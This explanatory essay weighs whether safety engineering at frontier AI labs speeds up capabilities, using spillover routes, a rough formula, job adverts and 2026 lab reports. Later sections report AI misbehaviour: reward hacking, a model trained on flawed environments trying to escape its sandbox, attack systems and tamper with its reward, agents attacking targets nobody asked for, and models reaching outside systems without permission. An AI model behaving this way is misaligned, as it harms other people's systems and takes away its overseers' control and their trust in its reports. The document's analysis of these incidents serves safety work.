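# Do safety engineers at frontier AI labs speed up AI capabilities through shared infrastructure?

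## Why safety engineers at AI companies may speed up AI progress

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They also employ safety teams, whose stated task is to reduce the harm the models could do. Much of what the engineers on these teams write is software for training, running and testing models. Colleagues who want to make the models more capable need the same kind of software, and if they use what a safety engineer has built, safety work may bring more capable AI sooner. Writers on AI safety call this a capabilities spillover, and Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika call it a "capabilities externality". No lab appears to have published a direct measurement of it. People who worry about AI risk disagree about how large it is and whether it does harm, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, answers "it's complicated" in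 *Should you work at a frontier AI company*.

Suppose an engineer works on an alignment team, which tries to get models to behave as people intend. The team's experiments depend on a service that takes large batches of prompts and returns the models' answers. The engineer rewrites the service, and the experiments run twice as fast. Other teams at the company then adopt it, including teams that work on raising the models' general ability. The engineer only meant to get safety results sooner, but the company may also finish its next model somewhat sooner.

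### What safety teams build

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into capabilities work, which makes models better at tasks in general, and two kinds of alignment work. "Alignment capabilities" meant developing training methods that make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" meant checking whether those methods had worked, for instance by attacking the model with hostile prompts or studying what goes on inside its neural network (interpretability). Safety teams also test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, such as classifiers that screen users' requests.

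All of this runs on three layers of software. Training infrastructure feeds data to a model, spreads the computation over many chips and monitors for failures. It also supports reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring rule rewards success. Inference infrastructure runs a trained model to produce outputs for customers or experiments, and includes the sampling service in the example. Evaluation infrastructure consists of test sets, software that scores answers, and sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can act without affecting real systems.

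The layers overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce answers before they can be scored, so a faster sampling service can shorten training as well as testing. Evaluation tools also serve both performance and safety work. An Anthropic job advert for an evaluation engineer describes dashboards that track training runs lasting several weeks, and automatic checks that detect when a model has got worse in "performance or safety properties".

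Safety research began to need much more engineering after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, according to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a recruiting post by Anthropic employee Andy Jones. Before then, Jones wrote, people in the field could mostly only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. Now they could run experiments on a real, if weak, system. Those experiments required custom software, with projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had the skills to build it. Researchers could no longer write a rough prototype and leave engineers to clean it up, because even the prototype took serious engineering.

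Jones reported that Anthropic did not sharply distinguish researchers from engineers, and that the distinction was disappearing at every industrial lab he knew. The GPT-3 paper listed two engineers first, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call one another. Jones's test for applicants was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. That test is not specific to safety. Jones had good reason to stress the need for engineers because he was trying to hire them, and his post describes 2021, but his point about skills is hard to dispute.

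Why not do the experiments on small models, with small tools? Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. Renting access to someone else's model was not enough either, since interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need the model in-house. A company that sells large models has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the engineering that follows from it is real. An Anthropic advert, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, compares the training of the team's analysis tools to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, with jobs spread over thousands of chips. The team also runs its own inference software, which lets researchers edit a model's internal activity halfway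 through a computation. (A product team has little use for that feature, so some safety infrastructure is probably too specialised to spread far.)

Safety work also benefits from speed. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and researchers often share a single access point and soon hit its usage cap. With so little time, doubling the sampling rate could let testers run twice as many tests before release. Any estimate of the spillover into capabilities has to be weighed against safety gains like this.

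### Four routes to faster progress

Safety engineers speed up capabilities work most directly when other teams reuse their code, as with the sampling service. How widely a tool spreads depends on practical details, such as whether the teams share a code base and a computing cluster, and whether the tool does what others need. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, mentions pressure on lab staff to use in-house systems even where open-source tools are better. That pressure would help a safety team's service spread to other teams.

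An early safety team at OpenAI built general tools for working with language models. Paul Christiano worked there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that a team formed in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models had to build "significant infrastructure for scaling and working with language models", because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. He does not say whether the GPT-2 group used any of it, so the case shows only an opportunity for reuse.

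A method can also spread without its code. Suppose nobody adopts the new sampling service, but the engineer explains over lunch how it groups requests so that fewer chips sit idle, and a product team builds the same technique into its own servers. RLHF spread this way. Christiano's team took it up as alignment research, and others put it into products. Test results and discoveries can have a similar effect. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that research on a model's dangerous abilities may inspire colleagues who hear about it to build new abilities. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* adds that developers can use a test for a dangerous ability as a target for improvement, and that a deep understanding of neural networks could make them more efficient as well as safer. These mechanisms are plausible, but that doesn't show how large their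 effects are.

Safety engineers sometimes move to product work themselves. For example, if a product's servers are struggling three weeks before a launch and the person who knows most about sampling is on the alignment team, a manager might lend her out for a month. This is easy if safety engineers have the general skills that Jones was looking for. The move can also be permanent. Christiano describes how some of his team began to apply their results in production, work that Ryan Lowe came to lead and that became a separate team. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists reassignment among the risks for prospective lab employees, partly because nobody can foresee it when accepting an offer. Lending out an engineer for a month also takes a month away from safety work, whereas the alignment team still has its sampling service after another team copies it.

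Safety engineers may also speed up AI progress without sharing any infrastructure. A company may decide not to train or release a model until certain safeguards are in place, so finishing them sooner shortens the wait. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out extra safeguards that it must introduce as models reach specified thresholds. If the faster sampling service let a team finish its safeguard tests in March instead of May, and nothing else delayed the release, the model would come out two months earlier.

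This happens only where the condition would otherwise delay the release. If the company would have released the model in March anyway, finishing the tests makes the release safer but no faster. Where the condition would cause a delay, it is odd to call the earlier release a side effect, since the rule exists so that the model can go ahead once it is safe enough. The two months count as a loss only to someone who thinks the standard is too low or values delay for its own sake. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. If companies adopted this proposal, the route would matter more, because the speed of safety engineering would help set the pace of the rest of AI development.

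### Spillover inside and outside a company

The sampling service mostly helps capabilities work at one company, because the code fits that company's clusters and models and rivals never see it. But if the engineer writes a paper on the new way of grouping requests, or releases the code, all labs, universities and start-ups can use it.

Keeping research secret therefore addresses only part of the problem. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. This policy limits what competitors learn, but it does not stop tools from passing from the alignment team to other teams within the company. It also leaves open whether to publish alignment methods, which Anthropic acknowledged are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". Withholding them has a downside, because published safety work can make every lab's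 models safer.

Spillover from an internal tool gives one company an advantage over its rivals, while spillover from a published method tends to help the whole field. Infrastructure mostly stays inside the company that built it, so its effect on the field depends on how rivals respond when that company pulls ahead.

### Whether faster progress does harm

Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, and finding out takes years of trial and error. Faster progress is a concern because it leaves less time to do this before such systems are built. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that safety-motivated research might itself accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies, and said it had to make every effort to avoid this.

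In September 2026 Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), considers that far too little and holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On either view, work that brings capable models sooner leaves less time for alignment.

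Christiano concludes that several effects cancel most, though not all, of what a slowdown would have gained. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, he argues, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up in a rush, with "faster and more abrupt change later". He would also rather have transformative AI arrive when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, since a field that starts from low spending has more room for a sudden jump. If a tool brings this year's models forward by six months, but the chips and power stations that later models need arrive no sooner, those later models come forward by less than six months, and perhaps by very little. Christiano also believes that most of the useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so later months are worth more to safety than earlier ones.

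The argument depends on whether early progress mainly uses up growth that would have happened anyway, or attracts money and people that would otherwise have stayed out. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* directly disputes Christiano's view, arguing that the downsides of closing such gaps early are much greater than they look, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities.

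The harm from speeding up AI progress also depends on when it happens. Christiano was defending work from 2017 to 2020. Amodei now wants to slow down, but he thinks doing so made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about future dangers. If both are right, speeding up progress by a week did little harm in 2019 but does considerably more in 2026. The best-documented cases of spillover come from the earlier period, so conclusions drawn from them may not apply to an engineer who takes a lab job now.

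Another defence of speed is that it matters which company or country leads. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He writes that this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

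By this reasoning, the sampling service could do good because it helps the company, provided that the company is the careful one. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a future lab employee, accepts the argument in principle but points out that it cannot be true of all labs at once. A lead also doesn't improve safety until the company uses it to delay a release or give up a sale. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has done so many times, and an engineer who relies on the argument is largely trusting the leadership to do so again.

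## Estimating how much one engineer's shared work matters

Without a published measurement, an outsider can only split the question into parts and roughly estimate each one. For the alignment engineer's sampling service, five estimates are enough. The values here are illustrative. They help show which facts about a lab matter most, but they are not evidence of what any lab has gained.

### A formula for days gained

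Research at a lab goes round in cycles: someone has an idea, writes code, waits for chips, trains a model or samples from one, reads the results and decides what to try next. Doubling the speed of one step does not double the speed of the cycle, because the other steps take as long as before. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, gives the overall speed-up S:

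S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle spent on the improved step, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. If sampling takes a tenth of the cycle and the new service doubles its speed, S is 1/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 1.05, so the cycle runs about 5% faster. Even an infinitely fast service would only raise this to 11%.

Turning the speed-up into days of progress takes three more numbers:

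Days gained = L × e × a × (S − 1)

L is the counterfactual lead, the number of days before somebody else would have built an equally good tool. The variable a is the share of capabilities teams that adopt the tool, and e is how much of the speedup in research cycles carries over to progress. If e is 1, 5% faster cycles mean 5% faster progress. If e is 0, faster cycles change nothing, because something else, such as the supply of chips, sets the pace. After L days the company would have had such a tool anyway, so it stops gaining time but keeps the days it has gained.

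The company gains about one day if another team would have built a similar service three months later, half the teams adopt this one, and e is 0.4. It gains about 64 days if sampling takes 30% of the cycle, every team adopts the service at once, nobody else would have built it for a year, and all the extra speed becomes progress.

| Input | Modest case | Extreme case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
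| Share of the cycle spent on sampling (p) | 0.1 | 0.3 | × 3.4 |
| Speed-up of sampling (s) | 2 | 2 | none |
| Share of teams that adopt the tool (a) | 0.5 | 1 | × 2 |
| Counterfactual lead in days (L) | 91 | 365 | × 4 |
| Pass-through to progress (e) | 0.4 | 1 | × 2.5 |
| Days gained | about 1 | about 64 | × 67 |

The tool is equally fast in both cases, so the whole gap comes from differences in the company using it. The lead matters most, followed by the share of the cycle spent on sampling. A manager could estimate both, along with adoption, from job logs and conversations with other teams, but could not estimate e this way.

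The extreme case is hard to believe because its inputs conflict. If sampling took up 30% of everyone's research time, many people at the company would want a faster service, and one of them would probably build it well within a year. A tool that nobody else would think of building for a year probably serves a narrow need, and few other teams will adopt it.

The service also speeds up safety research. If sampling takes up half of the alignment team's cycle, then in the modest case the team gains about 12 days of research, while capabilities advance by one extra day. But only one team gains the 12 days, whereas faster progress at a leading company gives everyone who is trying to make such models safe in time one day less to do it. If the alignment team does a tenth of all useful safety work, its 12 days equal 1.2 days of work by the whole field, so the tool's benefit and harm roughly cancel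 out. With the extreme inputs, the team gains 122 days, which equal about 12 for the field, and the field loses 64.

L and e drop out of this comparison if they are the same for both kinds of research. Whether the tool does more good than harm then depends on how far it spreads, how heavily each team relies on sampling, and how much of the useful safety work the alignment team does. (The comparison also treats all days of safety research as equally valuable, which Christiano would dispute.)

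### Whether faster research means faster progress

Better research is only one source of better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a system's capabilities as the result of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Among the estimates it collects, algorithmic efficiency triples each year while training computation grows four- to fivefold, so algorithms account for a little over 40% of yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. If research sped up and the supply of chips did not, only that part of progress would speed up, which is one reason to set e at 0.4. A newer estimate in the same paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would raise the share to about 60%.

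Research needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, adding 1% to one input raises research output by roughly 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. A tool that saves only researchers' time would therefore have an e of about 0.13, a third of 0.4. The sampling service's e is higher if it also produces more answers with the same chips.

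Duplication lowers e further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The penalty is probably smaller for speeding up the experiment cycle than for adding staff, since people who get results sooner can use them to choose the next experiment.

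*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research computing and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how readily a company swaps one for the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can get by with less computing, for instance by designing better small experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have no chips to test their ideas on.

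Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from their baseline model and about zero from their alternative model. The results differ because the models define the input differently. In the baseline model, the input is raw computation. The price of computation fell steeply relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing can replace people. In the alternative model, the input is experiments close in size to the company's largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with more staff.

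Both figures are uncertain because they rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, the baseline estimate drops from above 1 to 0.89. They also had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. The method still works if the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a ratio that changes over time could make the alternative estimate "badly wrong". Both of them later worked on the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

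This dispute matters less for a single tool. Substitutability determines how quickly extra labour loses value as more is added, which is crucial if AI systems multiply the research workforce a hundredfold. It makes little difference for a 5% speed-up, unless labour and computing are almost perfect complements. What the tool saves matters more. If chips are the bottleneck, software that saves typing does little for progress, while a service that gets twice as many answers from the same chips eases the shortage directly. Engineers who get more out of existing chips should therefore expect a higher e than colleagues whose tools only save people's time.

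They can also affect progress without going through the research cycle. A faster sampling service may shorten reinforcement learning itself, which the formula doesn't account for. For a sense of scale, Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. On a 90-day training run, that saves about a day, as much as in the modest case.

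### More code and more finished software

Studies of AI coding tools show that a large speed-up in one step can shrink by the time the work reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. With every generation of tool up to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code), but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

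Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, which makes the two strong complements. They also found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them.

Amdahl's law fits the commit and release figures if producing commits makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Almost tripling the speed of that step yielded only 30% more releases, and the sampling service only doubles the speed of a step that is probably smaller. Slow code review is part of the research cycle, so it already lowers p, the share of the cycle that sampling takes up, and should not lower e as well. Only obstacles outside the cycle, such as the supply of chips for the next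 big training run, should lower e.

The bottleneck also shows up within a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized maker of business software whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests, the batches of changes that developers submit for review. Pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, gave an estimated AI effect of 1.46 times. The company's total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% before the change to 68% afterwards, as automated review took over. The share of changes that developers later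 reversed did not rise.

This was an ordinary software company, not an AI lab, but its experience is relevant to how quickly a tool pays off. The developers' gains grew with use, from about 1.5 times after three months to about 2 times after nine. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could not be distinguished from zero. The formula assumes that every adopting team gets the full benefit on the first day. If teams need months to fit a new service into old code, and the lead is only three months, even an estimate of one day is too high.

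### Whether somebody else would have built it

*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, by 80,000 Hours, gives little weight to the common defence that many people apply for lab jobs, so somebody else would have done the same work, because it considers replaceability too hard to model. A job offer is some evidence that a person will do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra engineer increases the total amount of work. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if it would happen regardless.

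In the formula, L is smaller when an engineer is easier to replace, but it is seldom zero, since even an equally good runner-up might start two months later and begin with a different project. Someone other than the runner-up might also build a shared tool. For example, the runner-up might never have built a sampling service, but a product team tired of waiting for its own experiments might have. So an engineer can be hard to replace in the job and still have only a short lead on a particular tool.

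Replaceability can also reduce the benefits. If the product teams would have had fast sampling by spring anyway, the alignment team might have had it by then too, and the tool would do less good as well as less harm. Replaceability strengthens the case for the engineer's work only if the tool saves the alignment team more time than it saves the product teams. If the product teams would have built their own service within a month, while the alignment team would have waited a year, the modest case changes to about eight hours of extra capabilities progress and 49 days of extra alignment research. That could easily happen where product teams have plenty of engineers and safety teams are short of them.

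The moral point in 80,000 Hours' reply does not depend on L, but it applies only if the work is harmful overall, which is uncertain for a safety engineer. 80,000 Hours thinks that safety roles that speed up AI often reduce risk more than they increase it. Its point about scarce talent dates from 2024, when people still wrote nearly all the code at these companies.

### When models write most of the code

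Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 more than 80% of the code the company merged came from its own model, Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would with no AI. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, a figure that relied on ratings by its own models.

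Staff estimates need particular care. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey from a February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the survey's framing and METR's own past finding that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

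Anthropic's research has sped up much less than its code output has grown. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Research has lagged partly because people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

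Automation shortens the lead of the engineer with the sampling service. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours. The company would normally expect that to take two to three days of work. Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program to speed up. A model from May 2025 made it about three times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. With help like this, a colleague who wanted a faster sampling service could perhaps build one in two weeks. If L is 14 days and the other modest inputs stay the same, the gain falls from a day to three and a half hours.

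But automation also makes the remaining slow steps more important. Suppose sampling takes 10 hours of a 100-hour research cycle, and AI models halve the time spent on everything else. The cycle now takes 55 hours, and doubling the speed of sampling cuts it to 50. That makes research 10% faster, whereas the same improvement would have made it only 5% faster before automation. Each engineer can also produce more tools, and Anthropic says its staff now build exploratory ones that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Each tool may therefore matter less while an engineer's total contribution grows. Anthropic thinks people's remaining advantage lies in choosing what to work on. If that's right, much of an engineer's contribution will depend on which tools they decide to have built.

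A small head start could grow by itself if better models help enough to build their successors. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. The fourfold staff estimate, spread over the 16 points that separate a model of early 2025 from one of 2026, would mean a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is very likely too high, but they also see signs that the productivity gain from each point is increasing.

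In a model like this, a head start shrinks over time as long as the return stays below the threshold, because the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than the help that better models provide. A one-day lead gained in 2026 would then shrink to less than a day in later years. If the return were above the threshold, the lead would grow, and the formula would understate the effect of everything engineers build now.

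### What a company does with cheaper safety

The formula counts only the effect of other teams using the tool. It leaves out the time a company saves when its own safeguard tests run faster, which can go into more tests or an earlier release. Cutting the tests from eight weeks to four could bring the release forward by four weeks, compared with one day in the modest case. But an earlier release brings the next model forward only if work on that model was waiting for the release.

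Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* helps predict whether the company will use faster testing to test more or to release sooner. In this model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. Suppose employees who worry about the risks can get the developer to give up usefulness up to some fixed limit, perhaps because they could threaten to quit. They will ask for whatever adds the most safety within that limit. If testing becomes faster, they will ask for more of it, and the release date will stay the same.

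Redwood Research also describes a "rushed reasonable developer", who shares the safety engineer's values but has to hurry, for example because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. Such a developer would probably use some of the saving to run extra tests and some to move faster. It would also put more into safety if it became more capable overall, as long as each further gain in capability was worth less to it than the last. Some of the capabilities spillover would therefore improve safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice, because advances reach rival companies through products, new hires and conversations at parties.

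The model works badly when the pressure for safety comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the company then does what satisfies them. If an outside assessor accepts a fixed list of tests, a company that finishes the list in four weeks instead of eight has little reason to spend the other four on more testing, so all of the time saved goes toward an earlier release. Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation to occur and thinks outside pressure may matter more. An engineer can get some idea of which applies at a particular company by asking what sets the release date and what happened to the schedule the last time the tests got faster.

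## What job adverts and company reports show about shared systems

The easiest part of the estimate to investigate from outside a lab is who uses a tool, because companies describe their internal systems when they recruit people to build them. Job adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 describe tools for safety teams alone, tools for both safety and capabilities researchers, and general systems that safety teams also use.

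OpenAI's job advert *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is for an engineer to build internal applications for the company's Safety Systems organisation. Staff there use them to label data, review cases where a model failed and work out what to fix, particularly where vulnerable users are at risk. These applications are of little use to a team trying to improve a model's mathematics. But OpenAI also wants them to connect safety policy and data more tightly with "the model training cycle", so what safety staff learn reaches training. Their findings affect what the next model learns more than how quickly the company can train it.

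OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* is a safeguards role. The engineer builds systems that detect abuse and moderate content, works with the "entire engineering team", and helps measure and improve models' alignment with human values. Product teams accept an abuse detector as part of launching a product, not because it speeds up their own work.

Interpretability engineers at Anthropic have closer links to model development. Anthropic wants them to build tools that let other teams use interpretability to make models safer. They often work with the Alignment Science and Societal Impacts teams, and with the Pretraining team on a project called Interpretability Architectures. In August 2026 Anthropic was also looking for an early member of a new effort within the interpretability team to build infrastructure that gives researchers secure and convenient access to frontier models.

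This kind of research needed heavy engineering well before that. In 2024 the team extracted millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that often match recognisable concepts, from the model Claude 3.0 Sonnet. An older advert from Anthropic attributes the result to a large engineering effort. Engineers had to optimise sparse autoencoders, the networks that pick out the features, across many GPUs, and write software to display what they found. The April 2024 version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* also lists making the computing cluster more reliable for big jobs. Few people outside the team need the display software, but a more reliable cluster helps everyone who runs jobs on it, without their having to adopt anything.

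In the June 2026 version of its job advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic compares the infrastructure skills for the role to those required throughout the life of a production language model. It adds that interpretability now contributes to safety audits with real deadlines. An interpretability engineer could therefore probably move to a production team without much retraining, even if that team used none of her code.

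Two other Anthropic roles serve safety and capabilities research by design. One is on the evaluation platform with the dashboards and automatic checks mentioned earlier, which measures both and which Anthropic expects to influence training decisions directly. The other, *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools*, involves writing software that lets people in "AI safety and capability research" run complex experiments quickly. Nearly every research team might adopt tools like these, but because Anthropic planned them for both groups from the start, they aren't examples of a safety team's tool spreading.

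*Software Engineer, Research Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a job in Anthropic's Research Productivity department, which builds systems to speed up research across the company. Alignment researchers can benefit from these systems too. The department would probably have built something like the alignment engineer's sampling service before long, so her work probably made such a service available only a little earlier.

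Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Hardware Lead)* to join a small team that studies what advanced AI systems can do and builds defences. The team is part of the Policy organisation, so it probably has fewer occasions to share code with the people who train models.

| Role, and when it was online | What the engineer builds or studies | Main users | Link to training or product teams | Type of system |
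|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Engineering, OpenAI, August 2026 | Applications for labelling data and reviewing failures | Safety Systems staff | Product teams are partners; findings feed into training | Safety only |
| AI Safety, OpenAI, November 2026 | Abuse detection and content moderation | Staff who protect the platform | Works with the entire engineering team | Safety only, but part of the products |
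| Frontier Red Team, Anthropic, February 2026 | What AI systems can do, and defences | The red team | Belongs to the Policy organisation | Safety only |
| Interpretability research, Anthropic, January 2026 | Large experiments and tools for applying interpretability | Interpretability and other safety teams | Works with Pretraining on one project | Mainly safety |
| Interpretability infrastructure, Anthropic, August 2026 | Secure access to frontier models | Interpretability researchers | Depends on access to frontier models | Mainly safety |
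| Model Evaluations, Anthropic, January 2026 | Evaluation platform | Staff who measure capabilities and safety | Results influence training decisions | Shared |
| Research Tools, Anthropic, January 2026 | Software for running experiments | Safety and capabilities researchers | Serves capabilities research directly | Shared |
| Research Infrastructure, Anthropic, September 2026 | Systems that speed up research | Researchers across the company | Serves research of all kinds | General |

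An advert describes what a company hopes a new employee will do. None of these adverts gives the number of people who use a system or the hours it saves them. A moderation system and a training system could also share a library that an advert would not mention. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports pressure to use in-house software, which makes such overlap more likely. The adverts are decent evidence that Anthropic's safety and capabilities researchers share evaluation and research tools, but poor evidence of how far a safety team's own software spreads.

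### A safety overhaul of training infrastructure

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how safety concerns changed a system central to model training. Anthropic trains its models on a large collection of reinforcement learning environments. Some have faults that let a model earn the reward without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking, and others are impossible to solve without cheating. Software reviewed every environment before and during training, and a person had to judge each one it flagged. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. Configuration errors had also caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

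In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the software and the review process, and rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Reviewers flagged over 10% of the environments in production and let them back in only after they were fixed.

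This must have slowed capabilities work at first, but it may have helped later. A task that no honest attempt can solve wastes computing time, and a model that games its score doesn't learn what the task was meant to teach. Cleaner code is also easier to extend. Anthropic gives no figures for any of this, so it is unclear whether the net effect was to speed the company up or slow it down.

The evidence for a safety benefit is better. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training misbehaved less, and so did several models Anthropic had already released. But training only on faulty tasks is much harsher than the normal training mix, so the experiment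 doesn't show how much harm the review prevented.

A review like this can also limit how fast training improves. Suppose the reinforcement learning team writes 500 environments a week and reviewers can clear 300. If nothing enters training without approval, an engineer who doubles review speed raises the weekly supply from 300 to 500, which gives the capabilities team two-thirds more to train on. If unreviewed environments get in anyway, training gets 500 a week regardless of her work, and faster review only catches more of the faulty ones. Despite Anthropic's rule, its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

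### When training has to wait

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their research until new protections were ready. Both did so after their models got into outside computer systems or onto the internet without permission. These pauses are the clearest examples so far of the fourth route, in which capabilities work can't continue until a safety system is finished.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company had already stopped jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed these jobs one by one and let each resume when it was secure enough. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and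 in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure environments first, so the engineers who built those environments helped safety researchers before they helped everyone else. A company could do the same with other shared tools, for instance by giving its alignment team a faster sampling service a few months before other teams get it.

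OpenAI paused again in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. If one engineer had finished her repairs two days sooner, training might have restarted up to two days sooner, a bigger effect than the sampling service has in the modest case. The gain could have been smaller, because another repair might have taken just as long.

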